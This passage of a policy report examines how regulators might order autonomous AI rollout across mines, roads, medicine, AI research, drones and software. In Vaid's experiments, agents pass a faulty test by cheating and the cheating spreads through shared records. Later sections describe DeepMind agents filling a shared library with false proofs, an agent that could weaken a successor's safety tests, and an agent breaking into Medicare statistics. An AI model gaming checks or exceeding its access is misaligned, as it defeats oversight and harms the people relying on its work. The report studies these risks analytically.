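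Gans assumes that adoption in one part of the economy reveals as much about harm as adoption in any other part of the same size, so his model shows how much of the economy should adopt AI first but not which part. He also assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to adoption, which is why the best first step in the reversible case is either full adoption or none. A small trial could do better if its chance of revealing harm were more than proportional to its size. In the example with a 35% chance of harm, a trial in a tenth of the economy would be better than full adoption if it had at least a 66% chance of revealing the harm. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for a general audience, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

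Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the planner can act on the signal as soon as it arrives. Harms such as biased hiring take a long time to detect, so the first period has to be long enough for them to show, and they accumulate in the meantime. Learning by doing works best where failures are easy to see, so the value of early use depends on observability, which their model leaves out.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

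In practice people learn both ways. Some faults appear only when there are more trucks on the road, and others, such as worn insulation on a cable, appear only after years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back. Both larger scale and the passage of time can reveal whether the technology is harmful.

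The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and possibly much more. It is also keener to expand, because it bears only part of the harm or captures most of the gain. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much keener it is, so it looks for the policy that does best in the worst case.

The solution is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps expansion at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The company pays no tax and can do what it likes below the cap, but it cannot expand beyond it. The regulator then sets the next cap using what it has learned from the larger scale and the extra time.

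The cap works because a company that prefers to expand will stay below the limit only for a good reason. If it does, it has probably learned something worrying or expects to learn more soon, and a regulator with the same information would want to slow down too. The company's private knowledge can therefore make the rollout safer than the regulator could alone, while the cap prevents the company's eagerness to expand from making it less safe.

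Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator lets a company run up to five driverless trucks on a motorway in the first year. If their record is good and the regulator has found no new hazards elsewhere, it might raise the limit to 30 in the second year and 200 in the third. If a truck fails to detect a stopped vehicle, the regulator might keep the limit at five for another year. Unlike a fixed timetable, this rule makes the second and third limits depend on the evidence.

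Under this policy, the regulator always sets the limit it currently thinks best, so it will not later have reason to abandon the policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if there are only finitely many possible scales, no other policy with the same worst-case guarantee has this property. This matters because a company that expects the rules to change may expand or hold back to influence them.

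A cap also protects against misplaced confidence. An earlier model in *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes a company that learns only by expanding. Each step without a disaster makes the company slightly more optimistic, just enough to take the next step, even though a regulator with the same belief would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". Under a simple tax, the company might keep expanding until a disaster came, with no limit on how bad the result could be, whereas a hard cap would stop it at a known scale.

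Several of the assumptions fit autonomous vehicles poorly. Scaling up is not always irreversible, because an operator can take trucks off the road, as Osaka Metro did with its automated buses. Treating it as irreversible will often make the cap too strict. The guarantee also requires a company that is more eager to deploy than society is. A company that holds back a safe system because it fears lawsuits will stay below any cap, so raising the cap will not help.

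The regulator must also be able to measure scale. It can count trucks on a motorway, but it may not know how many copies of a software agent are running inside companies or what those copies are allowed to do. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them.

The model has only one technology and one scale, so it gives a speed for each domain but not an order among them. A planner could set separate limits for mines, motorways and software agents, and raise the limit for motorways when evidence from the mines justified it. The order would then depend on how quickly each limit rose. A domain with little potential harm would start with a high limit, while a more dangerous domain from which planners could learn a lot would start with a low limit instead of a ban.

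## When is starting with the safest domains the wrong choice?

Starting with the safest domains means using autonomous AI in mines and on test servers before hospitals and motorways. People keep doing the work in the meantime, and in some domains they do it badly. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and delaying autonomous cars means accepting any deaths they would have prevented.

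Suppose, with invented numbers, that haul trucks in mines cause 1 unit of harm a year with human drivers and would cause 0.5 without them. Cars on public roads cause 100 units a year and would cause 90 if they drove themselves. Automating the mines would then prevent 0.5 units of harm a year, and automating the roads would prevent 10. If inspectors can handle only one of the two this year, the roads should come first, even though a planner who looked only at the harm from machines would choose the mines.

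### What does waiting cost on the roads?

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a computer model that projects American road deaths decades ahead using eight variables, including how quickly people switch to autonomous cars and how fast those cars improve. The researchers used it to compare three policies, which would allow sales once the cars are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The 10% policy could save thousands more lives than the stricter ones over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

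Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the short term in most. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios in detail.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
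| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% better) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The model assumes that the cars improve by driving, so releasing them early also makes them safer sooner. In these two scenarios, though, slower learning explains only five of the 20 years of delay. The other 15 come from the rule, which would have kept the cars off the market until 2035 even if they had learned at the faster rate.

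Nobody sold a self-driving car that was barely better than human drivers in 2020. Waymo instead tested its cars under supervision and then ran a fairly small fleet of taxis, which had about 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A company can therefore come close to RAND's "nearly perfect" level, at least on city streets, without first selling millions of mediocre cars. This weakens the argument for releasing cars that are barely better than people, but strengthens the argument against delaying cars that are much better, because each year of delay now leads to more deaths.

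A 10% threshold is also very hard to check, because a small advantage takes far more miles to prove than a large one. If a fleet reduces deaths by a fraction *r*, and human drivers cause *d* deaths per mile, the distance it must drive to prove that it is safer is roughly

miles = (1.645 + 0.84 × √(1 − *r*))² ÷ (*r*² × *d*)

The two constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test succeeds. With 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet that is 90% safer would have to drive about 400 million miles to show it, and one that is 10% safer about 55 billion. Counting injuries instead would reduce the 55 billion to about 770 million, but injuries may not predict deaths reliably. A regulator who admitted cars expected to be only 10% safer would therefore be relying on a prediction.

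RAND's researchers did not recommend the lowest possible threshold. Kalra thought the right level was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because of the risk of a public backlash. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the work.

### How strong is the case for haste in medicine?

Doctors miss diagnoses too, and AI now does much better than doctors on some difficult tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* accompanied a paper in *Science* in October 2026 on MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on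 Complex Case Benchmark*. The system scored 80% on more typical emergency cases, and the doctors scored 47%.

These patients were simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the test worked. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must ask for everything else. Another AI model, which has the full case file, answers the questions. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, this model makes up a result that fits the case. A separate model marks the final diagnosis.

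The simulation seems to have worked well for its purpose. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the answers found only eight that might be a problem, and none that gave away the diagnosis. But the comparison was harsh on the human doctors. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 21 doctors in the earlier version could not look anything up or consult colleagues. The 2026 study gave doctors references but still compared the AI with individuals, whereas a hospital would send many of these patients to a specialist.

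A bigger gap for anyone considering autonomy is that the journal cases included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that is not there. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people who come to a clinic with headaches are seriously ill. A system that caught eight of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would raise about 58 alarms, 50 of them false. Some of those 50 people would then have scans, biopsies or drugs they did not need.

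The scores also cover only diagnosis, so they do not show whether patients would live longer. There is less evidence from real patients. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 model did better than doctors on emergency room diagnoses in a study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, but this part of the study covered only 76 cases. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive.

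### Starting with advice

A hospital can use a diagnostic system without giving it autonomy by having it suggest diagnoses and letting doctors decide. If doctors followed its advice in a random half of emergency cases, and the benchmark scores held in practice, their accuracy would rise from 47% to about 64%. That is half of the possible improvement, with a person still approving every step. Doctors who could tell good advice from bad would do better.

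Having the AI advise first also produces the evidence needed to decide later whether to let it act autonomously. The hospital can record every disagreement between the system and its doctors and check months later which was right. Microsoft plans a study of this kind with Beth Israel Deaconess, in which patients will talk to the system while doctors assess them independently. As with a self-driving car that has a safety driver, the system is tested on real cases before anyone depends on it.

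Under this arrangement, busy doctors may accept whatever suggestion appears on the screen, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. The hospital would then have an autonomous system without having decided to adopt one. Advice is also little help to a clinic with no doctor. There, autonomous AI should be compared with no diagnosis at all, as it was with no service on the bus route that had no driver, and a planner might accept autonomy earlier for narrow decisions such as ordering a blood test.

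### Why AI research is riskier than it looks

Under the rules about closed environments and reversibility, AI research should be one of the first domains to receive autonomy. Researchers do most of it in software, where tests catch many mistakes, backups can undo them, and there are no bystanders to injure. But other domains then use the models it produces.

An agent might write a training-data filter that mistakenly removes examples in which an expert admits to being unsure. The filter would run and pass its tests. An engineer could restore the old version in minutes, but nobody would, because nothing would look wrong. Six months later, the company would release a model that is overconfident in clinics, banks and help desks. Restoring the old version then would not correct the advice the model had already given.

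A flaw can also pass from one model to the next, for example when a company uses an older model to write or grade training material for a newer one. Let *H* be the harm a flaw causes in one generation, *s* the chance that the next generation inherits it, and *g* the growth in use between generations. The expected total is

*H* × (1 + *sg* + (*sg*)² + …) = *H*/(1 − *sg*), as long as *sg* is less than 1

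If half of all flaws pass to the next generation (*s* = 0.5) and use stays level (*g* = 1), the total harm is twice that of the first generation. If use grows by 60% each generation, the total is five times as large. If use doubles each generation, *sg* reaches 1, and every new generation adds as much expected harm as the first until someone removes the flaw. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of *s*, but the example shows why a mistake in AI research can cause far more harm than is visible where it happened.

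*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, puts AI research in the same high-stakes category as critical infrastructure and the military. It advises planners to consider the task and its setting together, then work out how a failure could spread to connected systems. It also recommends limiting an agent to the tools and permissions its task requires. These precautions do not depend on knowing a model's capabilities or inclinations, which researchers still understand poorly. The report does not estimate how likely a serious loss of control is.

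Besides causing accidents, AI agents could misuse the access they are given. A company that lets thousands of agents write its code and monitor its data centers gives them the kind of access it would give trusted employees. An agent that learned the wrong goals in training could weaken the safety tests for its successor or tamper with security work. This could happen before the company released anything, so a rule covering only released products would come too late.

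### Do human review and slow adoption limit the danger?

Many of these errors will probably be caught along the way. Large training runs are expensive, so people usually decide whether to start them. Companies test a new model before release, and customers can take months or years to give it important work. If three independent checks each missed 20% of flaws, only 0.8% would get past all three.

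It matters a great deal that the checks are independent. If the same AI model wrote the code, reviewed it and designed the tests, all three checks might miss the same flaws, and the share of flaws getting through could be close to 20%. Human review helps because people make different mistakes from the model, but only if the reviewers read what they approve. Slow adoption protects customers more than it protects the developer, because the developer can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends.

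The reply is much more convincing for some research tasks than for others, so "AI research" is too broad to have a single place in the order. An agent that writes code in a sealed test environment, with an engineer reading the results, is doing ordinary software work. An AI monitor that looks for unusual activity in a data center can improve security if the existing guards stay in place. But an agent that starts large training runs by itself, or replaces the people who run the safety tests, removes the checks that the reply depends on.

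### When one model serves many domains

Ranking domains separately also assumes that their failures are independent. Suppose AI runs ten services in a city and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given week. If the failures are independent, the chance of two or more in the same week is about 0.4%, and the chance of all ten is practically zero. If all ten use the same model and fail only because of a fault they share, which engineers call correlated failure, the chance of all ten failing together is 1%.

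The expected number of failures is 0.1 a week whether the services share one model or use separate models that fail independently, so adding up each domain's expected harm gives the same total. But ten failures at once can be much worse than ten spread over several years. For example, ambulances cannot cover for a failed telephone advice line if the dispatch system has failed too. If harm rose with the square of the number of services down, the expected harm would be about nine times as high with the shared model. A small example occurred in San Francisco during the 2025 power cut, when many taxis running the same software sent requests for help at once.

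A shared model also makes it easier to transfer lessons from a safe domain to dangerous ones, because one correction can repair all ten services. But sharing a model increases the risk that all ten fail at once. Buying from several suppliers reduces that risk, though by less than it appears to if their models learned from much the same data.

### Cheating that spreads

AI agents can also affect one another through the work they share. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of a single OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. An agent could honestly submit a correct program or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by tailoring its program to pass that test,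 which its instructions forbade.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' programs, with each program labeled as accepted or rejected. The results below come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
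| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabeled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Agents seem to have treated the label as permission. In one experiment, agents who saw no teammates' work cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. But permission cannot be the whole explanation, because many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. The record also showed them a method that worked.

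Vaid next built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the work of six neighbors. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest, and used no labels. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Warnings from the honest agents held the share to 12%.

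Several of the results are more reassuring. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a model's good behavior in one setting may not carry over to another.

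All of the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it is unclear how often this would happen in ordinary work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which nobody planted the cheat. A group of agents was working on mathematical proofs, and the platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library. Other agents found false proofs there while looking for good techniques, and the group soon appeared to have solved all 34 of its remaining problems. However, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is not yet clear how strongly cheating spreads this way. In one incident it examined, the agents that found a message board of exploits had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

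A pilot that tests one agent at a time can mislead planners. It would show the 7% figure, but the figure could rise to 94%, about 13 times higher, once agents began reading one another's work. A shared record can also connect domains that look separate, for example if billing agents reuse code that coding agents wrote in a test environment. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. He leaves open whether accepted cheats that enter a model's training data would have lasting effects, which is another reason for caution about autonomous AI research.

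### Which objections change the order?

The argument about AI research changes the order of domains most. Unsupervised work on training runs, safety tests and monitoring should move from near the front to near the back, even if an engineer could easily restore the files. Supervised coding in a sandbox can stay near the front.

Starting with the safest domains is the wrong choice when there is good evidence that a system in a riskier domain already does much less harm than people, because of the harm caused by waiting. Robotaxis on city streets meet that condition, so a planner should not hold them back until every mine and warehouse has been automated. Autonomous diagnosis does not meet it yet. The harm caused by waiting is a reason to let diagnostic systems give advice early, but the date for autonomy remains open.

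A planner can usually guard against correlated failure without changing the order of domains, by limiting how many essential services depend on one model, separating the records that agents in different domains can read, and testing agents in groups. The main exception is a service that others fall back on, such as ambulance dispatch, which should either wait until the services it backs up have a good track record or use a different model from theirs.

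## Do markets and regulators follow a safety order?

Metros and mines received autonomy before taxis and software, without a central plan. Companies automated work where doing so was profitable, once the technology was good enough and the law allowed it. The result partly resembles a safety order because surprises make a job both harder to automate and more dangerous. A metro tunnel has few surprises, so engineers could remove the driver there decades before they could on a city street.

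### What has set the order so far?

Labor costs favor automating machines that run day and night. A haul truck that runs continuously needs at least four drivers to cover the week. If each driver cost, for example, $150,000 a year at a remote mine, automation would save $600,000 a year per truck. Automating a delivery van that works one shift would save only one driver's wage, which is probably lower.

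The order also depends on who bears the harm from accidents. A mining company bears much of the harm its trucks cause, because it owns them, employs most of the people near them and loses production after a crash. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, automation helped both profit and safety, because the company needed fewer drivers and those who left the cabs were no longer at risk of being hurt in them.

The most profitable use of driverless trucks may not be the safest. Most people who die in truck crashes are in other vehicles, and insurance and lawsuits make the freight company pay for some of that harm but seldom all of it. In an invented example, a driverless truck earns $20,000 a year in logging and does $5,000 of harm, or earns $60,000 in motorway freight and does $50,000 of harm. A company that pays for half the harm keeps $17,500 in logging and $35,000 in freight, so it chooses freight. If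 it paid for all the harm, it would keep $15,000 in logging and only $10,000 in freight. Acemoglu and Lensman describe the same kind of reversal between the order companies prefer and the order that is best for society. Kodiak has considered logging but expects long-haul freight to make up most of its fleet.

Law can override the other forces. Until April 2026 California banned autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more from its roads, so Aurora and Kodiak concentrated their testing in Texas, according to a TechCrunch report carried by Sina.

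### Drones: more evidence for riskier flights

European law lets people fly small drones in low-risk conditions without permission and treats the riskiest flights much like crewed aviation. Operators in the "specific" category between these two need an authorization from the national aviation authority. Most applicants whose flights are not a standard type use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency adopted the current version in September 2025, in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

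SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, the level it treats as acceptable in crewed aviation. The more people a falling drone could hit, the less often the operator is allowed to lose control of it. Suppose one in 10,000 losses of control over nearly empty land killed someone. The operator could then lose control once every 100 hours and still meet the target. Over a town with 1,000 times as many people, the limit would be once every 100,000 hours.

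The method turns this reasoning into classes:

1. The ground risk class depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. Ten times as many people usually adds one class.
2. The air risk class, from a to d, depends on how often the drone is likely to meet crewed aircraft.
3. Together they give an assurance level from I to VI, which SORA calls the SAIL.
4. The level determines how much evidence the operator needs for 17 safety objectives, such as maintenance, crew training and a reliable radio link.

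The table covers two flights by the same drone. The drone is 2.5 meters across, has a top speed of 30 meters per second, and flies 100 meters up in uncontrolled airspace, out of the pilot's sight. The air risk classes come from a flowchart by Traficom, Finland's transport agency.

| | Over empty land | Over a town |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometer | Fewer than 5 | 3,000 |
| Ground risk class | 3 | 6 |
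| Air risk class | b | c |
| Assurance level | II | V |
| Safety objectives to demonstrate | 11 of 17, nearly all at the lowest standard | All 17, 15 of them at the highest standard |
| Evidence for the design | The designer's declaration | A type certificate from EASA, as for crewed aircraft |

The operator can lower the town flight's level by making the flight safer. A good enough parachute lowers the ground risk class by one, and the class can drop by one more because most people are under roofs. The ground risk class is then 4, but the level falls only to IV, because air risk class c requires at least that level. At level IV, EASA verifies the design without issuing a full certificate. Posting observers to watch the sky would reduce the air risk class to b and the level to III, at which the authority can accept the designer's declaration.

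SORA therefore uses the second rule, starting where the environment is closed. It measures how closed a place is by the number of people within reach, including those outside the planned route. For this drone, the operator must check the population up to 5.4 kilometers away, the distance it could fly in three minutes at full speed. An outdoor crowd of 50,000 within a kilometer of the empty land would require the strongest of three grades of containment.

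The operator can't fly without the authorization, so the method controls entry. To move from the empty land to the town, the operator has to provide the evidence required for the higher level. EASA does not automatically give credit for the safety record of the many small drones that fly without permission. This is sensible, because a clean record in easier conditions is poor evidence of safety in harder ones.

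SORA does not limit total harm, though, because its target is a rate. If drones flew 100 million hours a year and caused deaths at exactly the permitted rate, they would kill about 100 people annually. The method ranks flights by their risk to others, and because it applies whether a pilot or software is flying, it gives little guidance on how much autonomy to allow.

### Vehicles: California's permit stages

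In California, a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the rules the department adopted on April 28. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and the company must also prepare a safety case. Robotaxi companies must still meet separate requirements from the Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

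The same rules ended the ban on heavy trucks, which are now in the first phase. Popa reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026) that Aurora and Kodiak received the first testing permits in August. By late September Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver at the wheel, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026). The rules keep test trucks off most residential streets by barring them from roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except on a direct route between two places.

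The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety by itself. Even 500,000 miles without an injury would rule out only injury rates above about six per million miles, roughly eight times the average for American traffic in 2013. The requirement can expose a truck that fails often, but evidence about rarer and more serious failures has to come from the safety case.

California relies mainly on the fourth rule, observability. Companies must report miles driven, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that become stuck, so the DMV can calculate rates that it couldn't get from federal crash reports. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law, such as by passing a stopped school bus, which creates an official record even if the vehicle hits nothing.

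The permits control entry and make deployment easier to reverse. The DMV can limit one company's fleet size, speeds, locations or weather conditions without suspending its whole service. It could use the fleet-size limit much like the adjustable cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, raising it only as the evidence improves.

### AI in general: the EU's risk classes

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for.

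| Class | Examples | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Scoring people by their social behavior in ways that lead to unfair treatment | Bans the use |
| High-risk because of the use | Hiring tools, credit scoring, some law enforcement systems | Adds duties from December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk because of the product | AI in medical devices, machinery, toys and lifts | Adds duties from August 2, 2028 |
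| Transparency duties only | Chatbots, generated images | Requires disclosure or labeling |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Adds no duties specific to the class |

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every system in a listed sector is high-risk. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists the duties for high-risk systems, which include managing risks, checking the training data, keeping technical documentation and letting people oversee the system.

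Except for its bans, the Act mostly adds duties and does not control entry. The provider of a hiring tool usually assesses its own compliance and then sells the product. The Act doesn't require a successful small pilot first, or later stages in which the tool earns more autonomy. Many products such as medical devices, however, already need outside approval under their own safety laws.

Reversibility has a small role. When the European Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, one criterion is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. The record-keeping and human oversight duties also make failures easier to see. But the risk classes depend more on possible damage to health, safety and rights than on any of the four rules. The power to delete a company's database does not by itself put a coding agent on the list. Singapore's voluntary framework deals with such an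 agent more directly, because it calls for assessing what each action could do.

An amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses from August 2, 2026, to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for AI in products moved by a year. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* reported that the EU originally proposed the delay to give businesses more time while it simplified overlapping rules. The delay is awkward for safety because unfair hiring and lending decisions are among the slowest failures to be detected. Companies can spread such systems for 16 more months before they must keep records that would help people notice unfair decisions.

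### Do the categories keep up?

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) describes law lagging behind technology as a classic pattern and recommends periodic review as the normal way to regulate new technologies. Western Australia's code of practice for autonomous mines fell behind the technology. California took from August 2024 to April 2026 to revise its autonomous vehicle rules, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*, and Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas during that time.

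Apart from controlled areas and crowds, SORA's older version distinguished only "sparsely populated" from "populated" land, according to Traficom's *SORA risk assessment*. That version would have put the flight over empty land at level III instead of II. The new version has finer density bands, but the operator must use the highest density anywhere in the flight area. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, by the aviation consultancy Egis, shows that this can push a rural flight up to level IV.

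A single farmhouse would raise the example flight from level II to level IV, because a family of four in a map square 200 meters wide counts as 100 people per square kilometer. The operator would then have to either fly around the house or have EASA verify the drone's design.

EASA says it does revise the method. Its *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) reports that after nearly four years of use, operators and national authorities wanted clearer and simpler procedures. Operators can also correct an inaccurate map with local data or claim a lower risk when people are indoors, which would bring the farmhouse flight down to level III. California's DMV can respond to a new problem by restricting individual companies, without rewriting its rules, and the AI Act requires the Commission to review the high-risk list every year.

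### Do permits favor established companies?

A fixed mileage requirement is easier to meet for a company with a large fleet. If each truck drove 100,000 miles a year, five trucks would need a year to complete one of California's testing phases, while fifty would need about five weeks. The DMV says its rules support the industry's growth while making companies more accountable, but that does not address the disadvantage to small companies. A requirement based on how often a truck had handled particular situations might be fairer to them, and meeting it would be better evidence of safety.

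Established companies can also influence the rules. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) lists contributors from Wing, Zipline, DJI and Amazon alongside officials from dozens of countries. These companies know how drones fail, so excluding them would probably make the method worse, but they may also find its requirements easier to meet than a newcomer would. One of EASA's stated aims is a level playing field. Because low-risk flights need mostly declarations, a new operator can begin by flying over empty land without paying for a certificate.

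The AI Act gives companies a reason to launch early. It largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market at the deadline unless their design changes significantly, and the cut-off for this exemption moved when the deadline did, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that a competitor's tool released two months later would face.

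### Does strict regulation move the risk elsewhere?

California's ban kept driverless trucks off its roads, but the companies kept testing in Texas, so some of the exposure moved there. The industry group Chamber of Progress called the end of the ban "long-overdue", according to The Robot Report. The California Teamsters, a truck drivers' union, sued in August 2026 to have the new rules repealed. It argues that the DMV skipped a required study of the economic effects and gave too little weight to the danger to other road users. It also says that about 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs (Bonk, 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). Job losses would matter a great deal to drivers, but unlike the danger to other road users, they have no bearing on whether the trucks are safe.

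Regulators share methods to try to reduce the incentive to move. EASA adopted SORA 2.5 partly to make the rules more uniform across Europe. But a shared method can still produce different results. *Annex C* of the UK CAA's version generally starts uncontrolled airspace at air risk class c. Under the same table of levels, the flight over empty land would start at level IV in Britain and level II in the EU, although the British applicant can argue that a remote site deserves a lower class.

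Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the EU market. A company cannot avoid the duties by moving its offices. But market rules fit poorly with agents that a company uses only internally and that can still reach other countries' systems. For example, the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal was only in internal use.
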